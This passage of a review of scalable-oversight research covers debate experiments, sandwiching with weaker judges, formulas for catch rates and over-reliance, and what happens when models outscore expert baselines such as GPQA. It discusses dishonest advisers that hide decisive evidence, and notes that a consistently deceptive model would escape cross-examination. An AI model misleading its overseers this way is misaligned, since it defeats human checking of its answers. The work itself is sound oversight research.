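Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better debates from a newer model, GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. The researchers recruited 30 human judges, kept 21 after a selection stage, and tested them on 47 questions. The judges, who couldn't see the story, reached 88% accuracy with debate and 78% with a single adviser. People given only the question and the two answers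 scored 60%.

| Experiment | What judges could see of the story | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate | Full-text ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | All of it, for up to five minutes | 74.8% (story and excerpts) | 72.2% | None in the main results |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | 74% (single adviser) | 84% | 92.5%, estimated |
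| Khan and colleagues, AI debaters | Quotations only | 60% (unassisted), 78% (single adviser) | 88% | 89%, borrowed |

Neither ceiling comes from readers who took the same test. After each debate, Michael and colleagues asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the answer in the key was correct. The debaters called 10% of the answers arguable and thought another 3% were probably or definitely wrong. The researchers counted each arguable answer as half correct and put the ceiling at about 92.5%. This figure reflects the quality of the key more than how well people read. They note that the true ceiling may be higher, because a debater who disagrees with the key can still guess which answer the question writer intended.

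Khan and colleagues took their 89% figure from Pang and colleagues' untimed readers, who scored 89% on the harder part of the benchmark. They treat this as a lower bound because they used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. This selection makes the original readers' score on those questions 100%, the same problem that GPQA Diamond has with its validators.

### Quotations and arguments

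The experiments disagree partly because they compare debate with different baselines. In the two tests by Parrish and colleagues, judges in the main comparison group already had the excerpts, so the comparison measured only the effect of the arguments. In Khan and colleagues' study, the unassisted judges had neither quotations nor arguments, so the 28-point gain from debate includes the effect of both.

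Khan and colleagues separated the effects of arguments and quotations in a further test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. The judge did worst with arguments alone, better with both, and best with quotations alone. Free text made it easier for the side with the wrong answer to mislead the judge. This fits the earlier finding that excerpts helped online workers and arguments did not.

*L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that process long documents, reports that most QuALITY questions can be solved by extracting paragraphs from the text. This is compatible with Pang and colleagues' finding that skimming is not enough, because the hard part is knowing which paragraphs matter. A debater who has read the story can pick out those paragraphs for the judge.

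Giving the judge more text does not by itself improve accuracy, however. In Michael and colleagues' study, single human advisers revealed 5.8% of the story on average and human debaters 3.5%, yet judges were ten percentage points less accurate with an adviser. An adviser arguing for the wrong answer can leave out the decisive passage, which an opposing debater would have good reason to quote. In 52% of judges' mistakes with a human adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. Debate's advantage over a single adviser on these stories therefore seems to come largely from the debaters' competition over what the judge reads.

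### When the judge lacks skill

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) tested whether debate also helps when nothing is hidden from the judge. It used language models as judges on nine tasks, with 128 two-option questions from each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In five others, everyone had the same text and the judge had to rely on its own knowledge or reasoning. These five covered exam questions, school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions and GPQA. The ninth task used images.

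In the main experiments, Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters, and four models took turns as judge. The table compares debate with the judge's unassisted answers.

| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

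The last row is the most informative because this judge was the same model as the debaters. Debate made it more accurate when the debaters had an article it lacked, and less accurate when they had no extra information. The two judges in the middle rows were the best test of a skill gap, since they were weaker than the debaters but strong enough to follow them. Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped these two judges only slightly or not at all. All four models are now obsolete, but the contrast between the two kinds of task does not depend on any one model's score.

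If the article is hidden, each genuine quotation gives the judge a fact it could not have had before. The judge's unassisted score also tends to be poor, which leaves much room to improve. If nothing is hidden, the judge already has every fact in the question, and the debate helps only if the judge can follow the reasoning and tell which side has made a mistake.

Judges can misjudge an argument even when a debater points out its flaw. Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates on logic problems that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11, the judge had made its own logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't use that information. The judge already had everything it needed to solve the problem, so quotations wouldn't have helped.

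The two kinds of task also have different ceilings. When an article is hidden, the researchers can show it to the same judge and measure how much accuracy the judge lost without it. Every judge in the study did best when it could read the article, better than with any debate. When the gap is in skill, the researchers cannot give the judge the missing ability, so the ceiling has to come from a different model, a different person or the answer key.

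### How far the analogy goes

Access-gap experiments are meant to represent a future in which people supervise systems that know far more than they do. The analogy is weakest for the quotation checker, software that confirms a quoted sentence appears in the source. A judge can understand a verified sentence from a story, but a novelist could not learn from the check whether a sentence in a chemistry paper applies to the reaction in question.

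Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a different story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell that it was invented. They add that stronger models may have knowledge that is hard to cite or to check with any specific tool. Kenton and colleagues also doubt that people supervising a much stronger system would have anything as reliable as the quotation checker.

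Kenton and colleagues tested a version of GPQA in which debaters could quote from an expert's written explanation of the correct answer. They say this made the questions much simpler. The quotations could supply expertise only because an expert had already solved each problem and written down the reasoning, and the judge had grounds to trust the source. This wouldn't work for a question that no expert can answer, because nobody could write the explanation.

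*FindTheFlaws* (2025) introduces datasets of flawed reasoning with the errors marked. It describes several common types of oversight task, such as school mathematics problems and questions about specific aspects of long texts, as arguably unrepresentative of the difficult problems that will need human oversight.

The argument for withholding text or time is that no other method lets an experimenter choose the size of the gap between expert and non-expert. If a team recruits non-chemists, the gap is of unknown size and varies from person to person, whereas a team that hides a story knows exactly what the judge is missing. It can hide the whole text or half of it, and allow five minutes or thirty. The same person can also be the expert on one story and the non-expert on another, as in Michael and colleagues' experiment, so the two roles need not differ in intelligence or motivation.

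That is close to true for people but not for models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) weakened a model judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its visible answer to fewer than fifty words, so that it would be unlikely to solve the problems alone. Extra rounds of debate helped this judge more than the standard one. The closest equivalent for people is a time limit, which reduces the time for both thinking and reading but leaves the person's knowledge unchanged.

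Because experimenters control access gaps, these gaps are good for testing whether an oversight method brings hidden evidence to light. Debate between capable opponents passes that test on short stories. But this result is weak evidence that judges could assess reasoning beyond their own ability, because the experiment mostly doesn't require them to. Michael and colleagues list this among their limitations, describing the gap in their experiment as a limited notion of an expertise gap.

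### Newer experiments with people

Another limitation of the story experiments is that judges had no prior opinion about the answers. In 91% of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Two later experiments with human judges instead used factual claims about the real world, about which people may hold firm and mistaken beliefs.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested people on claims about COVID-19. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Accuracy with the adviser fell most among people who had started with mainstream beliefs, from 63.4% to 55.9%.

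In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues ran a larger set of experiments with 507 people and gave the debaters no privileged access to the answers. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. The topics were ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about their topic.

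Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a single adviser, accuracy showed no real change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison somewhat overstates debate's advantage, because the debate group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. An accuracy of 57.6% is also poor for two-option questions, where guessing gives 50%. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%.

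These gains meet a relative standard, since the judges improved on their own starting point, but they are far smaller than the 28-point gain in Khan and colleagues' experiment. The studies differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to the hidden text, but Kenton and colleagues also found debate less useful when nothing was hidden.

### Weaker models in place of non-experts

Kenton and colleagues used artificial sandwiching, in which a weaker model takes the place of the non-expert. Model judges are appealing because they are faster and cheaper than people. Kenton and colleagues' experiments took about five million calls to language models, while Khan and colleagues' human study took over a thousand hours of paid judging. A team can use model judges to try dozens of variations, then test the most promising ones with people.

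Artificial sandwiching also lets researchers control how unreliable the expert is. In an early discussion of the idea, one researcher suggested a chess experiment in which a weak player asks a much stronger one for advice, and the stronger player gives a random or deliberately bad move a fixed fraction of the time. If the weak player still improves, they have learned something from an adviser they cannot fully trust. The researcher worried that this might reduce the problem to learning from a noisy signal. An adviser that errs at random is easier to deal with than one whose errors are persuasive.

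Another participant in that discussion objected that debates over multiple-choice questions leave out the interesting part of sandwiching, which is getting a capable system to learn what a less capable person wants. On this view, the small model should stand in faithfully for the human, with its own goal to convey, and people should also be able to use any tool that works for it.

Results from model judges are also an unreliable guide to how much a method will help people. In Khan and colleagues' study, debate raised accuracy by 28 points both for human judges and for the best model judge, which went from 48% to 76%. But a single adviser raised people's accuracy by 18 points and the model's by only 6, so debate's advantage over an adviser was 22 points for the model and 10 for people. The model judges were overconfident and favoured longer arguments, while human judges in debates tended to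 be underconfident.

Text is also harder to withhold from a model judge, which may have seen it in training and could answer from memory. The QuALITY stories in these experiments are in the public domain, and Michael and colleagues thought it likely that GPT-4 had already seen them. The judge in Khan and colleagues' study scored 48% unassisted, which suggests that this was not a problem there, but a team using a current model would need to measure that model's unassisted score or use unpublished stories.

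In Carro and colleagues' experiments, models and people did not respond to debate in the same direction. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not a significant change, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. All three were weaker than the debaters, but they started with much higher accuracy than the human judges, so they were poor substitutes for people who did not know the subject.

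The researchers tried to correct for this by instructing models to hold false beliefs about the topic. Claude Sonnet 4 then started at 13.1% accuracy and fell to 8.1% after the debate. A person may give up a false belief when the evidence is good, but a model may keep defending one because it was instructed to hold it.

How well the debaters know the answer may explain some of the variation among model judges. Carro and colleagues cite *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) as finding that, when nothing is hidden from the judge, debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Experimenters can guarantee this advantage in an access gap by giving the debaters the text, but in a skill gap they have to measure it using questions with known answers.

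## Reading an assisted score close to the expert's

An assisted score close to the expert ceiling doesn't by itself show that the oversight worked, because it can come from a strong model or from knowledge people already had, as well as from careful checking. Suppose non-experts working with a model score 92.7% on a test where experts score 94%. If the model alone scores 95%, the non-experts would have scored higher by accepting all its answers.

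### Right answers kept and wrong answers caught

An assisted person can reach the right answer by keeping a right answer from the model or by replacing a wrong one. The assisted score is the sum of the two:

assisted score = p × a + (1 − p) × c

Here *p* is the model-alone score and *a* is the share of the model's right answers that the person keeps. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of the model's wrong answers on which the person ends with the right answer. On a two-option question, rejecting a wrong answer is enough to count as a catch, but with four options a person can notice the mistake and still choose another wrong answer, which does not count.

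Two invented cases show how much the total can hide:

| | Strong model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Model-alone score, p | 95% | 75% |
| Right answers kept, a | 97% | 95% |
| Catch rate, c | 10% | 60% |
| Assisted score | 92.7% | 86.3% |

On 1,000 questions, the strong model makes 50 mistakes. Its users catch five of them and overturn about 29 correct answers. The weaker model makes 250 mistakes, and its users catch 150 of them and overturn about 38 correct answers. The second group scores 6.4 points lower, but its result is much better evidence that people can supervise a model.

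Improving on a strong model is also harder. A model with 95% accuracy gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so overturning 1% of the right answers cancels out correcting 19% of the wrong ones. People who keep 97% of the right answers must correct 57% of the wrong ones to match the model. At 75% accuracy the ratio is three to one, and people who keep 95% of the right answers need to correct only 15% of the wrong ones.

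If an experiment reports only the assisted and model-alone scores, readers can sometimes work out a minimum catch rate. The second group beat its model by 11.3 points, so it must have caught at least 45% of the model's mistakes, even if it kept every right answer. The first group's scores give no such minimum, because people would score 92.7% whether they kept 97.5% of the right answers and caught no mistakes or kept 92.3% and caught every mistake.

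### Knowing the answer already

A person who already knows the answer will override a wrong one from the model without reading its explanation, so catching an error does not require evaluating what the model said. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants in Bowman and colleagues' 2022 trial benefited from a simple strategy of answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's answer.

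If *k* is the share of questions a person knows, the expected score is

k + (1 − k) × p

A person who follows this strategy keeps all the model's right answers, and the catch rate equals *k*. The person does catch real errors, but would catch none on questions that nobody taking part could answer.

The scores published by Bowman and colleagues allow an illustrative calculation of what their participants could have scored with this strategy. Unassisted people scored 57.2% on the MMLU exam questions, partly by luck. If they knew a share *k* of the answers and guessed among four options on the rest, then *k* = (0.572 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.43. The model alone also scored 57.2%, so using its answers for the remaining 57% of questions gives a predicted score of 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or 75.6%.

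| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers known, k | 43% | 31% |
| Model-alone score, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Predicted score | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Observed assisted score | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Predicted score, with the model's best prompting method | 80.4% | 77.3% |

The match on MMLU is close enough to be misleading, because the prediction depends on two doubtful assumptions.

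The prediction assumes that people judge their own competence accurately. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports that overestimating their own competence can keep people from relying on an AI system when they should. Such people would override some of the system's right answers and score lower than predicted.

The calculation also assumes that people's knowledge is independent of the model's errors, but questions that are hard for a model are often hard for people too. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-5-mini with ordinary online participants on questions from eight benchmarks. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions and the majority human answer on 49.9%. If the errors were independent, the majority answer would have been right and the model wrong on about 15.5% of questions, but the actual figure was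 8.9%. If the MMLU participants' knowledge overlapped with their model's to the same degree, the predicted score would fall to about 68%. Something else, such as skilful questioning, would then have to explain the remaining seven or eight points.

The samples are also small. Each observed score comes from about 400 answers, with four people answering the same 100 questions, so the margin of error is at least four points either way. Participants beat the prediction on QuALITY by 4.8 points, which is weak evidence that they did more than answer on their own or defer to the assistant. A better reason to think they did more is that, with five minutes for a long story, they could have known few answers in advance but could look up the assistant's quotations.

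The strategy could therefore have achieved anywhere from roughly 68% to 80% on MMLU. Participants could have reached 75% without examining any of the model's arguments, though that does not prove that they examined none.

The strategy also becomes less useful as models improve. Its gain over the model alone is *k* × (1 − *p*), which was about 18 points on MMLU. The same knowledge would add two points to the score of a model that got 95% alone, and probably less, because the remaining mistakes would tend to be on questions that few people could answer.

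### Longer conversations and wrong answers

Recchia and colleagues looked for signs of this strategy by counting how many messages participants sent before answering. They used transcripts from the 2022 trial, along with transcripts Bowman's team gave them from a replication with a stronger model.

| | Average messages before a right answer | Average messages before a wrong answer | Significant difference? |
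|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 | Yes |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 | Yes |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 | No |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 | No |

On the original MMLU questions, participants were most accurate when they asked the assistant nothing. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a right answer, and 15% lower odds in the replication. Participants were also right less often when they had restarted the conversation, although Bowman's participants had recommended restarting as a way to cross-examine the assistant.

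The answer-or-defer strategy would produce this pattern, since people who know the answer don't need to ask. But people also ask more about hard questions and get more of them wrong, so the transcripts would look the same even if questioning had helped on those questions. Participants also sent more than four messages on average before a right answer, which is a lot for someone who is only deferring. Recchia and colleagues claim only that the strategy may explain some of the improvement. An experiment could separate the explanations by randomly limiting how many messages people may send.

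### Questions that people could not answer alone

For their Study 1, Recchia and colleagues wanted questions on which prior knowledge would be of little use, so they chose contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one per topic. They selected the questions so that the model, when asked directly beforehand, had answered exactly three of each person's four correctly, which fixed the model-alone score at 75%.

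Participants first stated how probable they thought each answer was. Then they questioned the model freely, without using the web, and stated their probabilities again. Half of them also read two model-written arguments, one for each answer, before the conversation. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

The preprint gives the model they talked to as GPT-4 in some passages and GPT-3.5 in others. The version published in March 2026 lists gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 for Study 1 and gpt-4-0613 for Study 2. Both are OpenAI models from 2023 that newer models have long since outperformed.

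| | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 55% | 51–58% |
| After it, without the two arguments | 69% | 65–73% |
| After it, with the two arguments | 73% | 69–77% |
| After it, all participants | 71% | 68–74% |
| Model alone | 75% | Fixed by the design |

Participants gained 16 points from the conversation but still did significantly worse than if they had accepted every answer. Compared only with their unassisted score, this result would have looked like a success.

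The preprint gives enough detail to work out both parts of the score. The model's initial answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants ended with the right answer in 72 of them, a catch rate of 37.5%. They kept about 82% of the model's right answers. On the questions the model got wrong, participants would have done better to ignore it and toss a coin, which would have caught half of the mistakes.

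Recchia and colleagues read all 72 of those conversations to find out how the participants had succeeded:

- In 20, the model had changed its mind since the researchers first asked it, and it argued for the right answer throughout.
- In 40, participants drew contradictory statements out of the model, pieced together information from several questions, or did both.
- In 6, they learned nothing useful from the model and were apparently lucky.
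- In 4, they seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant.
- One participant consulted an outside source, and another already knew the answer.

Questioning therefore seems to have exposed a mistake in 40 of 192 cases, or about 21%. The researchers point out that even this may not carry over to better models, because a model that was deceptive or had consistent false beliefs would not contradict itself so readily.

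The two arguments made no significant difference to overall accuracy, although the researchers had predicted an improvement. They did make participants move less towards the model's answer, and participants who had read them were more accurate when that answer was wrong. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, so it needs a new test. Such an improvement is also easy to miss in the assisted score, because when only one answer in four is wrong, raising accuracy on those questions by 16 percentage points adds just four points overall.

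The group that read both arguments had worse Brier scores, which measure how far people's stated probabilities were from the truth. Recchia and colleagues suggest this is because the other group deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right. People can therefore appear well calibrated overall because they trust a good model, while being confidently wrong whenever the model is wrong.

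Some of the benefit of skilful questioning may also come from the model itself. The researchers had GPT-3.5 imitate each participant's questioning on 72 new questions. It scored 75% on these by itself and 84.9% when imitating one participant who had held particularly long conversations. They think the extra steps gave the model a chance to correct itself. If an experiment compares people with a model that had to answer immediately, some of the mistakes people are credited with catching may be ones the model would have corrected with better prompting.

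### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

Study 2 gave people more time and a way to check. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who worked through 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered much the same subjects as before, and GPT-4 again answered 75% correctly.

1. Participants read the question and stated how probable each answer was.
2. They read GPT-4's answer and explanation, knowing that its answers were correct most of the time but not always. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.
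3. They stated their probabilities again.
4. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using generative AI.
5. They stated their final probabilities.

The group with the research questions scored 73% and the other group 74%, which was not a significant difference. Neither group beat the model. Ten more people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of the ten scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 assisted participants, while two others scored 50% and 58.3%. Ten people are too few for a precise comparison, but their scores don't suggest that seeing the model's answers helped.

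Researching online made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer, whether it was right or wrong. One participant became more confident in a wrong answer after finding nothing that specifically disputed it and concluding that the AI must be correct. Another could not follow the legal question and sided with the AI because it is right "more often than not".

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. They distinguish it from automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and pay too little attention to evidence against it. In this experiment, people confirmed their existing belief that the model was probably right.

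Some extra confidence is reasonable when someone looks for a flaw and finds none, and on a particular question the evidence online may support the wrong answer. But over many wrong answers, people who weighed their findings well should on average have become less confident in them. Participants did not, although the experiment contained only 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect. Participants did show some judgement, because they moved less towards GPT-4's wrong answers than towards its right ones.

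Weak research questions also contributed. Experts judged that only 39% of the research questions GPT-4 had written for those 12 questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In the first wave of the experiment, the group that received GPT-4's research questions did slightly but significantly worse than the other group, 72% against 74%. The difference disappeared in a smaller second wave, in which participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Confidence in wrong answers still rose despite the bonus.

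These results concern simple methods, two-option questions and people without expertise. Recchia and colleagues do not take them as evidence against stronger methods such as debate over several turns.

### Over-reliance and its opposite

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance lowers *c* and under-reliance lowers *a*. Some studies instead report how often people switch to the AI's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that this describes how much people rely on the advice, and that it is harder to measure whether they should have.

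People can raise the catch rate by becoming more suspicious of everything, but they then reject more right answers too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which studies language models as overseers, therefore treats an overseer as a detector with two separate properties that an accuracy figure would merge: how well it tells correct recommendations from incorrect ones, and how readily it accepts any recommendation. For two-option questions, a rough measure of the first property is *a* + *c* − 1. It is 0 for someone who accepts everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin, and 1 for someone who makes no mistakes. The participants in Study 1 score about 0.2.

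Jain and colleagues varied how much of an AI fact-checker's work people could see. The fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time on the 280 sentences it was least confident about.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Its search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |

With the quotations, people's overall accuracy was 73.3%, exactly what the formula gives. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy was 86% where the AI was right. But where the AI was wrong, they did significantly worse than people who had no help, so there was no overall gain. The quotations were the only form of help that raised accuracy in one column without lowering it in the other.

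The first row of that table also shows why a catch rate needs a baseline. The 64% catch rate is only slightly higher than the 61.5% of the same sentences that people judged correctly without any help. Jain and colleagues add that the AI sometimes reached a wrong verdict from sound evidence, so some catches may reflect good evidence from the AI as much as good judgement by the person.

The effect of each kind of help also changed with practice. In a later round, the same pool of raters had become much better at the task without help, and the quotations no longer made a significant difference. Seeing the AI's full output, with its verdict and confidence, now made them less accurate than they were alone.

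Xu and colleagues found a similar imbalance with a newer model. On 122 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence, people scored 28.4% alone and 38.3% when they saw its two most likely answers with explanations. The model scored 37.7%, less than one question below the assisted people. Their accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the model was right, but only by 5.3 points where it was wrong, which was not significant. People tended to fixate on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

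Over-reliance varies in severity. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing legal cases against a list of requirements. The assisted reviewers caught most of the AI's mistakes. They accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unassisted reviewers got right, but they gained more from the AI's correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

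Experts can also notice a mistake without correcting it. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos and showed the ratings to experts. The experts said they disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. But they revised their own ratings in only 21% of cases where the AI was wrong, hardly more than the 17% where it was right. Counting each stated disagreement as a caught error would make these experts look like better overseers than their final ratings do.

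People's answers before they see the model's can show where catches come from. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases into four outcomes, one of which is over-reliance, where someone starts with the right answer, receives wrong advice and switches. A common summary of such data is relative self-reliance, the share of cases in which the person held firm when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. *Knowing About Knowing* calculates it only from cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) uses a similar measure for advice from language models.

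Relative self-reliance counts only the model's mistakes on which the person initially disagreed with it, so it leaves out the most interesting cases for sandwiching. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes on two-option questions. A person starts with the right answer on 50 of them and keeps it on 30. On the other 50, the person starts with the same wrong answer as the model and corrects eight. Relative self-reliance is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and the catch rate is 38 out of 100, or 38%. The eight corrections are the best evidence of oversight, because neither the person nor the model had the right answer at the start.

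### Advisers that are wrong half the time

A model that is right 95% of the time makes few mistakes on which to test people. To estimate a catch rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, an experimenter needs about 96 wrong answers. Collecting them takes about 1,900 questions at the model's natural error rate, or about 190 if the experimenter assigns the model to argue for a wrong answer half the time.

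This is one reason Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues randomly assigned their single advisers to argue for the right or the wrong answer. With *p* fixed at 0.5, the assisted score is the average of *a* and *c*, which is how Khan and colleagues calculate it. A judge who always accepts the adviser's answer scores 50%, so nobody can come near the ceiling by deferring. The design also shows why judges fail. In Khan and colleagues' study, judges' mistakes came from failing to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser about five times as often as from trusting it without plausible evidence.

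An adviser that is wrong half the time makes the evaluation less realistic. People who use a real model usually know that it is right most of the time, which tempts them to stop checking, but they have no such reason to trust this adviser. Recchia and colleagues worry about a further version of this problem, in which evaluators can guess what the model would claim and lean towards it before the oversight method begins.

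An assigned mistake may also be easier to catch than a natural one. Kenton and colleagues, who used language models as judges, compared advisers assigned an answer to defend with open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it prefers. Judges did about equally well in both cases when the adviser argued for the right answer, but when it argued for a wrong one, they did worse if it had chosen that answer than if it had been assigned it. A model may argue poorly for a claim it would normally reject, and its natural mistakes may fall on questions that are also hard for the judge. For either reason, catch rates measured with assigned advisers probably overstate how often judges would catch natural mistakes.

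Measuring *a* and *c* with an unreliable adviser and then putting a realistic *p* into the formula does not correct for this, because neither figure is a fixed property of the person. The judges with a GPT-4 adviser in Michael and colleagues' study had an *a* of 74% and a *c* of 87%. If they behaved the same way with a model that was right 95% of the time, they would score 74.7%, about 20 points below the model alone. But real users would soon learn to trust such a model more, which would raise *a* and probably lower *c*.

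Recchia and colleagues compromised by using a model that was wrong on a quarter of the questions, and they told participants about its errors in general terms. Participants still had reason to trust the model, and it made more mistakes than a stronger model would have. But all 106 participants in Study 2 judged the same 12 mistakes, so their more than a thousand judgements give a precise catch rate for those 12 and a much less precise one for GPT-4's mistakes in general.

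They recommend open consultancy as the baseline for future tests. In the 2026 version, they write that they know of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the adviser in which an oversight method beat open consultancy. Jain and colleagues' result comes close, since people who saw only quotations did significantly better than people who saw the AI's verdict and confidence, but that comparison covered only sentences the AI was unsure about.

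### What to report beside the ceiling

A paper that reports an assisted score near the expert ceiling should also report five other figures, each of which rules out a different misreading of the result.

| Figure | Reading it can exclude |
|---|---|
| Model-alone score, with the best prompting available | People's checking produced the high score, when accepting every answer would have done as well |
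| Share of right answers kept, a | A high catch rate reflects good judgement, when people were rejecting answers indiscriminately |
| Catch rate, c, beside unassisted accuracy on the same questions | People found the model's mistakes, when they missed most of them or already knew the answers |
| Calibration, separately for the model's right and wrong answers | People know which of their answers to trust |
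| Intervals, with the number of distinct model mistakes | A small gap to the experts, or a high catch rate, is more than chance |

Calibration can worsen while accuracy improves. In the 2022 trial, Bowman and colleagues measured calibration error as the average difference between people's stated confidence and their accuracy. On MMLU, the assistant raised accuracy by 18 points, but calibration error rose from 6 to 12 points. On QuALITY, calibration error fell from 17 to 7 points.

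The confidence interval matters most for the catch rate, because strong models make so few mistakes. If a model scores 95% on 100 questions and people catch two of its five mistakes, the estimated catch rate is 40%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 85%. The assisted score from the same 100 questions would have a margin of error of only about five points, and could look like a reliable match with the experts' score.

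## When the model is more accurate than the experts

Sandwiching assumes that the experts are more accurate than the model. If the model outscores them, assisted non-experts can also beat the experts by accepting every answer the model gives. The expert score is then no longer an upper bound, and the share of the gap that non-experts close no longer distinguishes good oversight from bad.

Suppose non-experts score 50% alone, experts score 80% and the model scores 90%. Three groups of non-experts then work with the model:

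| What the group does | Assisted score | Share of the gap to the experts closed | Net share of the model's mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 90% | 133% | 0% |
| Spoils more right answers than it corrects wrong ones | 88% | 127% | −20% |
| Corrects half of the model's mistakes and keeps all its right answers | 95% | 150% | 50% |

All three groups scored higher than the experts. The group that scored 88% made the model's answers worse, yet it closed 127% of the gap between the non-experts' 50% and the experts' 80% ((88 − 50) ÷ (80 − 50) = 1.27). The measure becomes unstable when experts do little better than non-experts. With experts at 52%, the same group would have closed 1,900% of the gap, and with experts at 50% the formula would divide by zero.

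The last column starts from the model-alone score instead:

net share of mistakes removed = (assisted − model-alone) ÷ (100% − model-alone)

This formula doesn't need an expert score, but it needs an answer key that is correct on the questions the model gets wrong. If the key came from experts who are right less often than the model, many of the model's apparent mistakes will be the experts' mistakes.

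An expert score that the model has passed can still serve as a minimum. In this example, a hospital that wants advice at least as accurate as its doctors' could set an absolute standard of 80%, and all three groups would meet it. But the hospital wouldn't know how much better the supervision could have been.

### Ten months on GPQA

GPQA, a set of "Google-proof" science questions, suited sandwiching well when it appeared in November 2023. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 scored 39% at the time, slightly above the non-experts' 34% and far below the experts' 65%.

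Ten months later, OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that its o1 model had outscored the people with PhDs it recruited to answer the 198 questions of the Diamond subset. The model scored 77.3% with one attempt per question. The experts scored just under 70%, according to the press coverage reproduced in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*.

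The 69.7% expert figure for Diamond given earlier probably comes from this test. The other figure, 81.3%, is the score of the experts who validated the questions, according to LabIndex. Their answers helped decide which questions went into Diamond, so the people OpenAI recruited afterwards make a fairer comparison.

By September 2026, models scored far above the experts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its current flagship model, gives that model a score of 96.0% on Diamond and five other models scores between 92.6% and 95.3%. These are OpenAI's own figures, and each is the model's best result at any effort setting. Astra's score corresponds to about 190 right answers, against about 138 for the recruited experts and 161 for the validators, so the choice between the two expert figures no longer affects whether the model is ahead.

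Astra's score also leaves only about eight wrong answers for an overseer to catch, and some of those may not be wrong. LabIndex cites an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that about 8% of the questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid. If that estimate is right, Astra's answers must have matched the key on at least eight invalid questions, because it missed only about eight questions in total.

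An average across subjects can hide where the model has overtaken the experts. In 2024, o1 scored 92.8% on the physics questions in GPQA Diamond, 69.2% on biology and 64.7% on chemistry. Chemists may well have remained ahead of it in chemistry, but confirming that would require the experts' scores by subject. OpenAI claimed only that the model was better at solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. A team that wanted to keep an expert ceiling could have tested chemists on the chemistry questions and, if they outscored o1, kept using those questions for a while.

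### Doctors who start from the model's answer

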